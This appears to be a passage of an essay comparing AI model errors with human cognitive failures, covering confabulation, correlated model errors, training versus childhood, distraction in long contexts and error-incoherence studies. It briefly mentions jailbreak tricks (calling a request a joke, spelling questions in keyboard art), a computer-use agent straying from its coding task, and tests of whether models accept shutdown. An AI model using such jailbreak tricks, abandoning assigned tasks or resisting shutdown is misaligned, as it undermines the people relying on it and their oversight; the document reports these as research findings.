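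The usual word for these false statements, "hallucination", fits poorly. In psychiatry it means perceiving something that is not there, and a model that only processes text perceives nothing. In 2023, Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued for "confabulation", the term for a false account that a patient with a memory disorder gives sincerely, often to fill a gap. This term describes the model's behaviour better, because the model's false statements are fluent and plausible, and the term does not imply an intention to deceive.

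The causes differ, however. Patients typically confabulate after a brain injury has impaired their memory or their ability to check it. A model that guesses has lost no such ability, and if its training rewarded guessing, it has no dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. Its closest human counterpart is a healthy student who guesses at an exam question.

### The comparison with aphasia

People with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke, speak fluently but often make little sense and have trouble understanding others. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), Takamitsu Watanabe's group at the University of Tokyo asked whether the activity inside language models resembles activity in these patients' brains.

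They modelled that activity as a landscape of valleys, much like the one in Hopfield's memory network. They used brain scans of people at rest to find the most common patterns of activity and treated these as the valleys. They then simulated a ball wandering at random over the landscape and recorded how long it stayed in each valley and how often it moved between each pair. For both measurements they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if a few dominate.

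Brain activity in the 52 patients with receptive aphasia, which includes Wernicke's, moved between valleys more unevenly than in stroke patients without aphasia. Patients with more uneven movement tended to have worse comprehension. Watanabe and colleagues then applied the same analysis to four language models: ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and a Japanese relative of Llama. All four scored high on both measures, which placed them closer to the patients with Wernicke's aphasia than to healthy people.

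Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia, so finding no significant difference between them and the models is weak evidence that the two are alike. The models also had deeper valleys than any of the human groups. The researchers compared resting brains with each model's activity after it had responded to random input, which assumes that the two states correspond. Very different processes could produce equally uneven movement.

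The study also did not test whether models with more uneven activity make more false statements, so it does not link the landscape to the errors that prompted the comparison. Technology Networks' *AI Mistakes Mirror Human Brain Condition* quotes Watanabe as saying, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage." Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the causes may differ. They attribute patients' symptoms to stroke damage in the networks that match words with meanings, and models' false statements to faulty knowledge from training.

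### Are AI errors scattered and hard to foresee?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the resemblance between human and AI mistakes is mostly superficial. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, increase with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of doubt. Society has built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders think that a language model's errors, by contrast, are spread almost evenly across subjects and come with no sign of doubt. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong.

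Some of the mistakes language models make resemble people's. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can in an opinion poll. Models favour familiar names such as "America", and they can lose facts in the middle of a long document. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people, but others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters.

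The claim about doubt is right about what models write but not about what goes on inside them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that after GPT-4's initial training, the probabilities it assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but that further training weakened the match.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found more of this hidden information. They asked 15 models whether various claims were true, and trained simple classifiers to judge the same claims from the models' internal activity. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims in their written answers, while pairs of classifiers both accepted 9.1 per cent. The classifiers' confidence also helped to show which of the jointly accepted claims were false, ranking a false claim and a true one correctly 77 per cent of the time. But the detectors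 tested are not yet dependable, because on unfamiliar kinds of claim they managed only about 65 per cent, where chance would give 50.

The errors are also less scattered than Schneier and Sanders suggest. McCoy's group correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do badly when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

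Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. If people tend to choose the same wrong options, the models' errors are more like human errors than they appear. Kim and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with people who took the test, so their results show that the models' errors follow a pattern but not whether people's errors follow it too.

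How to correct errors depends on whether they are scattered or shared. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words, which a person would find intolerable, and combining the answers. This works well against scattered errors. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and failed independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Von Neumann's voting machines also depended on the assumption that failures were independent.

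*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can do worse than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote missed a correct answer given by at least one model on about 14 per cent of the questions.

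Choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one version of their test, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, two related models would both accept 9.8 per cent of them, and two unrelated models 8.2 per cent. Making each model more accurate usually reduces these shared errors more than making the pair more diverse.

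When two systems have the same error rate, ρ equals κ, so the formula also applies to the vision results. Suppose that a person and a network each misjudge 20 per cent of a set of pictures. With the κ of 0.07 that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured between people and ResNet-50, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent of the pictures. Two networks with a κ of 0.71 would both be wrong on about 15 per cent. Because the person and the network mostly fail on different pictures, a person checking the network's answers could catch about three quarters of its mistakes, while a second network could catch only about a quarter.

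## Since 2017: training compared with a human upbringing

Turing expected that a child machine would take about as much teaching as a child, and in 2016 Cegłowski still thought that the first AI might need decades of it. Developers have trained models much faster, on far more language than any child meets. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A token of English text is about three quarters of a word, so that is roughly 25 trillion words, between 300,000 and a million times as many as a child hears by 12.

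DeepSeek's figure is not unusual. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of words. The totals have grown quickly. Meta's Llama 2 used 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported 15.5 trillion. It is harder to find out what the text consists of. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 27 releases whose weights anyone can download. The developers gave the size of the training text for 23 of them, but they did not adequately break it down by subject or type of source for any of the 27.

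These totals exaggerate the difference in one way, because a model's training text also covers things nobody learns from conversation at home, such as tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages. A fairer comparison is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and test it on something every child learns, such as grammar.

### Models on a child's budget

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first year, about 56 per cent of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 per cent came from sources suitable for children. The main grammar test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

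The winner of the 100-million-word category chose correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Llama 2, which was trained on thousands of times as much text. The best small model scored within about three points of people. With 10 million words, the winning design still scored 80 per cent. Most of the grammar in this test therefore does not take trillions of words to learn.

But the small models had advantages that children lack. The first challenge did not limit how often models could reread the text, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that entries with more training computation scored higher. The organisers later capped training at about ten passes through the text because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Bazin, Barberousse and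 Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, add that picking the better of two sentences is easier than judging one by itself, which people can do. They also found that child-directed speech did not reliably help the models. Only about 19 per cent of the training text for the second challenge's winner was speech.

Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first challenge, concluded that a model can learn robust rules of language from roughly as many words as a human learner encounters, but that nobody had yet got a model to learn them in a humanlike way.

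Other abilities do suffer when models train on little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children. The small models also could not learn a new task from a few examples in their context. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the internal mechanisms for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

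McClelland had admired people's ability to use a trick after hearing it once. A large model can often do the same with a trick described in its context, but only after training on far more words than a person hears in a lifetime. Some of that training seems to teach the model to learn quickly, which a baby may be able to do from the start.

### What a newborn already has

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A foal can stand within hours of birth, which leaves little time for trial and error. In his view, animals are born with highly structured brains that let them learn the rest very fast. An artificial neural network, by contrast, usually starts from random weights.

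The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A person has 86 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying which cell each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 2 × 10¹⁶ bits in total. The genome has some 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it is more than three million times too small. Zador calls this the "genomic bottleneck". Evolution must have compressed the wiring into general rules for growing it, and Zador suggests that engineers could look for similar rules. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models the process as an outer loop of slow evolution and an inner loop of an animal's own learning. The bottleneck between the loops pushed the simulated networks towards simple, reusable circuits.

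If Zador is right, comparing a model's training with a childhood leaves out evolution, which accounts for most of the human side. A model's first round of training would have to provide some of what evolution gave the child, so training on as much language as a person would hear in a few million years seems less excessive.

One limit of the argument comes from the bottleneck itself. A genome that small can hold rules of growth and some strong tendencies, but not an English vocabulary. A child still has to learn thousands of words from experience, and does so from so little language that a model trained on the same amount would converse poorly.

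How much grammar is inborn is a separate dispute. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because they reliably learn the right grammar even though what they hear is consistent with infinitely many. Nobody built such constraints into the BabyLM models, yet they learn much of the grammar in the tests, which weakens the claim that grammar can't be learned without them. Children may still have these constraints, and Bazin and colleagues take the models' remaining shortfall as a sign that models and children compute differently. Zador's argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because it is based on animals in general, few of which need grammar.

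In comparing the flaws of AI systems and people, where a trait comes from matters more than how much learning took place. A person may fear snakes partly because of an inherited tendency, but a language model that writes fearfully about snakes can only have learned to do so from people's writing.

### Early damage

Researchers have also found some close parallels with childhoods that go wrong. A child who grows up with blurred vision in one eye may never see well through it, even after surgery or glasses correct the fault, because the brain learns to rely on the other eye. The same fault in an adult does no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a similar critical period in networks that recognise objects. They blurred the training pictures for a while, then switched to sharp ones and continued training for many more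 rounds.

If the blur at the start lasted too long, the network never fully recovered. A spell of blur did the most damage around the 30th pass through the pictures, when the network was still improving fast, and a later one did little or none. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Both leave the fine detail intact, so the early layers could keep learning to detect edges and textures. The effect also appeared in a network with a constant learning rate, so it doesn't depend on the common practice of shrinking the rate during training, which would make early damage hard to repair.

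*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a version closer to the condition in humans. The experimenters cut each picture into a left and a right part, sent the parts through separate pathways, and blurred only one. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the network performed, even after another 180 training passes with both parts sharp. Deeper networks showed more lasting damage.

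Critical periods in children and neural networks have partly the same cause. Early input settles which connections become strong, and later learning builds on them. But a child's critical period also closes because the brain matures, as inhibitory cells develop and chemical changes stabilise the synapses. A network's critical period depends instead on how far training has progressed and how many layers the network has.

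Early experience can also mislead a learner even when it isn't degraded. Programs that learn from rewards often store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. At first the store is nearly empty, so they train on the same few events again and again. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such programs fit these events too closely and then make poor use of better evidence. In an extreme case, they trained a simulated four-legged robot very heavily on its first 100 steps of experience, and it failed to learn to run even after hundreds of thousands of new steps.

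To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of the network to random weights and let it relearn from the stored experiences. This improved results on Atari games and on the control of simulated bodies. They took the name "primacy bias" from psychology, where it means the excessive weight people give to what they learn first. The likeness is mostly in the behaviour. People tend to interpret later evidence in the light of a first impression, or simply pay less attention as it goes on. The program had trained too many times on a tiny sample, and the nearest human case would be a pupil who has practised one past exam paper so often that they can't make sense of any other.

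### Losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic interference destroys old learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite fault, in which a network that has been learning for a long time gradually loses the ability to learn new things. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy on each new pair fell from about 89 per cent early on to about 77 per cent by the 2,000th task. A network with no intermediate layers does roughly as well, so those layers were no longer helping.

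A neural network can become harder to train over a long run of training, much as older people learn many things more slowly than children. Ageing tissue is part of the reason in people, but a network has none. Instead, some of its units stop responding, others come to duplicate each other, and the weights grow large, which makes further change harder. Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning by continually giving a few little-used units new random weights. An adult brain, by contrast, adds few new cells, if any, in most regions. Chatbots with fixed weights do not develop this problem while people use them.

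### Sleep for networks

The parallel with sleep is closer in its cause. During sleep, the brain reactivates patterns of activity from the day. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* reviews evidence that two stages of non-REM sleep help consolidate new memories, and proposes that sleep also adjusts synapses so that competing memories interfere less.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, tested sleep-like replay on networks that learned several tasks one after another. After a new task, they cut the network off from its training examples, fed it noise, and changed the weights by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Patterns from old tasks reappeared spontaneously, and the network regained the ability to do tasks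 that it otherwise failed.

Hopfield and colleagues' unlearning weakened the patterns that came up, whereas Tadros and colleagues' method worked largely by strengthening them. The fault (new learning overwriting old in shared connections) and the remedy (replay) both have counterparts in the brain, so this is the best match of the four. However, the match is to a theory of sleep, and the network had a sleep phase only because the experimenters imposed one, not because it grew tired.

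Replay also works without anything like sleep. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) describes a network that generates approximations of earlier material and practises them alongside the new. Computers, unlike brains, can also use the simplest method, which is to keep perfect copies of the old examples and mix them in with the new ones.

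### Learning on the job

At the engineering company Bosch, models predict when machines will need maintenance, but the machines produce so much sensor data that storing it all and retraining repeatedly is too expensive. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of records covering 25 product configurations to test continual-learning methods, which update a model on new data while preserving what it has already learned. These methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. Models that keep learning are therefore already useful for narrow jobs with measurable results.

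Most large language models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, still have weights that don't change during use, so they rely on saved notes to carry anything over from earlier work. Programs that write code often keep these notes in a file, such as a project's conventions or a mistake to avoid.

A memory file does some of what learning does. It can hold a fact, a preference or a rule, and a person can read and correct it. But the model has to read the note every time, it loses anything nobody wrote down, and it keeps only as much from practice as words can convey. In McClelland's terms, the model has a neocortex that no longer changes and no hippocampus to teach it, so the closest human case is a patient with damage to the hippocampal system who relies on a diary. Unlike the patient, the model has not lost an ability, since its developers built it to work this way.

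DeepSeek V4 has a context of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. That is enough for a large project but much less than a person takes in over a career. A developer can train the next version on what users and agents did with the last one, so the product improves with experience even though no single model does.

### Prediction, examples and rewards

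A model's training looks a little like schooling. First the model predicts text, much as a child absorbs language from the people around it. Then it imitates examples of good answers, as a pupil copies worked solutions. Finally it attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, as a pupil does exercises and has them marked. For Kimi K2, this last stage included practice in real and simulated environments.

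The first difference between training and a human upbringing is the order of lessons. Schools start with easy material, whereas a model is usually trained on nursery rhymes and research papers in the same week. Many BabyLM entrants tried to find a better order by sorting the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but none of these brought consistent gains. Bazin and colleagues report better results when the order depended on how the model was responding to the data, although that may have little to do with how children learn. A good tutor also adapts to the pupil, but children cannot start with quantum mechanics, whereas a model loses little by training on advanced material from the start.

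Teachers have also helped less than one might expect. In 2025 the challenge let a larger model act as the teacher. The winning pupil model wrote endings for stories, and its teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Its overall average was 37.6, while the best of the organisers' own models, which learned only from text, reached 43.5. Choshen and colleagues dropped the category the following year because no model with a teacher had beaten the models that learned from text alone. They also dropped the category for text with pictures, since no entry had beaten the organisers' models. Neither result shows that teachers or eyesight are useless to a child. Turing had already noted how little information a reward carries, and a score for a story is a poor substitute for a parent who points at a dog and says its name. Captions are likewise a poor substitute for seeing the dog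 run.

A child also wants things from the people who teach it. It asks for milk, finds out which words work, and chooses what to look at next. A model makes no requests during its first stage of training, and its predictions don't change the text it is given next. Training by reward is closer to childhood in this respect, but it comes last, when the model can already write an essay.

### One education for every copy

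The greatest difference is that a model needs to be trained only once. A developer can then copy it in the time it takes to copy a file, while each new child has to learn from the beginning. If a million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro run at once, its 25 trillion words of training text come to 25 million per copy, about what a child at the low end of the range hears by the age of 12.

Developers can also combine the training of several models in one, which schools cannot do with pupils. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different fields, using examples and rewards, and then trained a single model to match them. The single model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those the relevant specialist would have given.

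Copying a model also copies its faults. A bad teacher harms a few classes, and their pupils go on to other teachers. But if a model has learned a false rule, or picked up bad conduct from narrow training, every copy has it from the start. The copies may behave differently in different contexts, but asking several of them for a second opinion is a weak check. People who grew up in different homes make more varied mistakes, which gives a society some protection.

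A correction spreads the same way, at least where the developer runs the model. Copies that people have already downloaded keep the fault until their owners replace them. Developers can also change the training text, the model's equivalent of a childhood, and train a new model. Researchers found that models trained on the BabyLM text sometimes produced hate speech, and that this supposedly child-friendly collection contained a higher share of toxic sentences than the text used to train BERT, an older and larger language model. Choshen and colleagues released a cleaned version for 2026 so that entrants could train new models without the worst of the toxic text.

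## Since 2023: distraction and loss of direction in long tasks

Every copy of a model starts with the same faults, but a single copy can also go wrong partway through a task. This matters more now that developers use models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. A person doing such work might get bored, tired or distracted, and agents sometimes behave as if the same had happened to them.

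### How attention works in a language model

To choose the next token, a language model has to work out which parts of its context matter, and it does so with the calculation called attention. The network turns its current position into a list of numbers called a query, and every earlier token into a list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score. The network then converts the scores into shares. A token with score s gets

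share = eˢ / (the sum of e^score over all the tokens),

where e is about 2.718. The shares always add up to one, and the network collects information from each token in proportion to its share. A large model does this many times in every layer, with different queries and keys, so one set of shares may follow the grammar while another looks up a name.

Because the shares add up to one, each added token reduces the shares of the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and all the irrelevant ones score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the relevant token gets 148/248 of the weight, or about 60 per cent, when there are 100 irrelevant tokens. When there are 10,000, it gets 148/10,148, or about 1.5 per cent. Training can make up for this by raising the relevant token's score. A score of 9.6 would bring its share back to about 60 per cent, even with 10,000 irrelevant tokens. A long context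 therefore makes the task harder but doesn't set a fixed limit on how well the model can do it.

Human attention is also limited, which is how James Reason came to put cat food in his teapot. But people also get bored and tired during a long, dull job, and their attention drifts even when nothing around them distracts them. A model that sorts a hundred invoices, each in a new context, is as likely to get the last one right as the first. If all hundred are in one context, the model's attention is divided between the last invoice and the 99 before it, and accuracy may fall. The drop resembles fatigue, but it goes away as soon as the earlier invoices are deleted from the context.

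### Early tests and the Yellowstone episode

In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, usually containing a number, to simple arithmetic problems. Models of the time then solved far fewer of the problems, although an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped. Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason in writing stayed highly accurate on these problems, even when they reasoned at length.

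In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information best when it came at the beginning or end of a long context. In the worst cases, a model given documents with the answer in the middle did worse than it did with no documents. People who have just heard a list also tend to remember its beginning and end best, but they have to rely on memory, whereas the model still has the whole text in its context.

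The best-known case of a distracted AI dates from October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* mentions two mishaps while staff were recording demonstrations. In one, Claude clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In the other, it left a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

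Futurism's *Nature Lover* joked that a human employee who did this would have "a terminal case of being bored on the job", but also warned against treating models as people. Windows Central's *Anthropic shares hilarious demo of Claude AI ditching a coding prompt* included a similar reaction in its headline, "Claude has ADHD, this is very relatable".

Anthropic did not explain the episode. Claude was bad at using computers, which is enough to explain it without boredom. It scored 14.9 per cent on a standard test on which people generally score 70 to 75. It worked from a series of screenshots, so one stray step would have put pictures of a park in its context, which could have made another such step more likely. It might also have learned from human writing that people at computers wander off to look at scenery. One recording is not enough to tell which of these happened. Running the same task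 many times would at least show how often Claude did this.

### Outdated information

Models can fairly easily ignore irrelevant text that looks nothing like the answer, but they have more trouble ignoring text that used to be the answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of updates, such as a patient's successive blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each item. The main test had 46 items, each updated up to 400 times. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, and many models ended near zero. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right item.

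Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old learning gets in the way of new. Someone who drives to their old address after moving house makes the same kind of error. Context length was not the main cause in Wang and Sun's test. When they kept the text the same length and changed only the number of items the model had to report, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly perfect with two items to below 5 per cent with 46.

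People cope better with this kind of interference. In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall got worse at first and then levelled off, apparently because they drop outdated associations as they take in new ones. People can also forget on request to some extent. When Wang and Sun told the models to forget all earlier values of an item, it hardly helped, and the errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange into the stream, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered. The models then seemed to treat everything before it as a finished task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

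Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each item. With 300 values per item, the models got 25 per cent of the first values right on average but only 3 per cent of the latest. In comparable experiments on people, new material usually disrupts memory of the old more than the reverse. The models therefore share a human weakness, but in them the old material mostly disrupts recall of the new.

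Chattaraj and Raj attribute the pattern to the way attention works in these networks. *Learning to Forget* (2026) similarly points out that every stored token takes part in every attention calculation, so the standard design cannot shut out an old entry completely. But Chattaraj and Raj's results show that the weakness varies among models built this way. Over the whole range of difficulty, OpenAI's o1 did more than eight times as well with first values as with latest ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well with both.

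*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of models as they made such errors. In one of its dialogues, a user who once learned best from pictures now prefers reading, and later mentions that the visual style is no longer current. When asked for the user's latest preference, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". The current preference was still present in the network, but the model failed to use it, as with the words that models could recognise but not produce. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, a simple classifier that read its internal activity gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent, compared with at most about 6 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

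Attention explains much of this failure. If the current value scores two points more than each old one, it gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight as any one of them, but eight old values together outweigh it. Guo and colleagues found that in Qwen, the old values' share of attention was about 19 percentage points larger when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Redirecting attention to the current value, without further training, corrected most of the errors when the question asked for that value directly. This is good evidence that attention helps cause the errors. Old memories also compete with new ones during recall in people, so the causes are broadly alike, but nobody has shown that the brain settles the competition by a similar calculation.

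Newer models fail only on harder tests. When one item had 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots in a warehouse, and asked what was in a slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and on nine others it ran out of room before finishing. When given a list of the final contents instead of the log, both models answered every question correctly. Few people could follow such a log in their heads either, but an ordinary program would follow it without error, and a model that can write and run programs could use one.

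### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

People who lose their way in a problem often do better if they slow down and think. Gema and colleagues looked for cases in which more reasoning makes a model do worse. In one test, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five distractors, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and asked how many fruits it had, to which the answer was always two.

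With little or no written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the mathematical distractors and to about 80 per cent with the code. Its written reasoning shows that it took up an irrelevant detail, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the detail. It also tried to use everything in the question, which works in most exams but didn't work here. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though it also wrote less. It was more easily misled when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, and treated the question as a difficult one. This is close to Reason's finding that people fall back on what is familiar.

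A model that is already going wrong may write more, so a long answer is not always the cause of its errors. Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. They did not see this drop when they asked R1 to reason for longer. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both tests, so length itself probably caused some of its errors.

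The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also compares shorter and longer answers to the same questions. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with better results on two sets of questions and worse results on two others. With distractors, it was associated with worse results on all four sets and for every model tested.

### The hot mess theory

Some researchers have drawn larger conclusions from the way AI systems lose direction. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) introduced "the hot mess theory of intelligence" in an essay questioning the fear that a very intelligent machine will relentlessly pursue a wrong goal, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that only counts grains of sand. He argued that people, the most intelligent creatures we know, change their minds, work against their own plans and want incompatible things. Cegłowski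 had made a similar point with the example of a roommate who played video games. Sohl-Dickstein hypothesised more generally that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with fourteen scientists he knew. Some of them drew up lists of animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models, with 60 entries in all. One group ranked the entries by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Neither group knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

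The survey measures opinions, and the scientists disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot study and suggested another explanation for the result, which is that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of what it does. He also pointed out that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. If effectiveness is roughly ability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves a consistent goal, an agent with an ability of 100 and a fraction of 0.3 achieves more than one with an ability of 10 and a fraction of 0.8.

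### Measuring error-incoherence

In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Anthropic's fellowship programme replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks again and again, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. This ratio is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and approaches 1 if its failures follow no consistent pattern.

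One version of the measure uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right answer. If the first of four options is right, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that always picks the second option answers (0, 1, 0, 0). Its error is 1² + 1² = 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Another model might be right seven times in ten and spread its other answers evenly over the three wrong options. Each wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

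| Answers to one question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 7 times in 10, the rest scattered | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| The same, after averaging 4 runs | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Two models with the same accuracy on a test can score differently on this measure. A model that always gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 30, scores 0. A model that answers every question correctly 70% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered, scores 0.8.

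Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks were difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations involving safety, such as whether it would accept being switched off. The models all date from 2025 and are now well behind the best ones.

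On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of the reason is that hard questions take more reasoning. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task and found that longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones but much more incoherent. Yet when they gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. More reasoning therefore doesn't in itself make errors more incoherent. An unusually long attempt may be one in which the model has strayed and is trying one thing after another.

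Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models, but they were about as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions, where the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

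In theory, averaging E runs reduces variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves bias unchanged, as the last row of the table shows for four runs. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini for up to 32 runs. They suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, much as von Neumann found that a stored signal decays if nothing restores it.

### What the measure leaves out

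In their summary, Hägele and colleagues illustrate the hot mess with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry" and causes a meltdown. None of their experiments tested for anything like this. Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs and does not detect whether a model lost track of its task during any of them. A model that followed a different plan in every run without getting distracted would score high, while one that fell for the same distractor in the same way every time would score 0.

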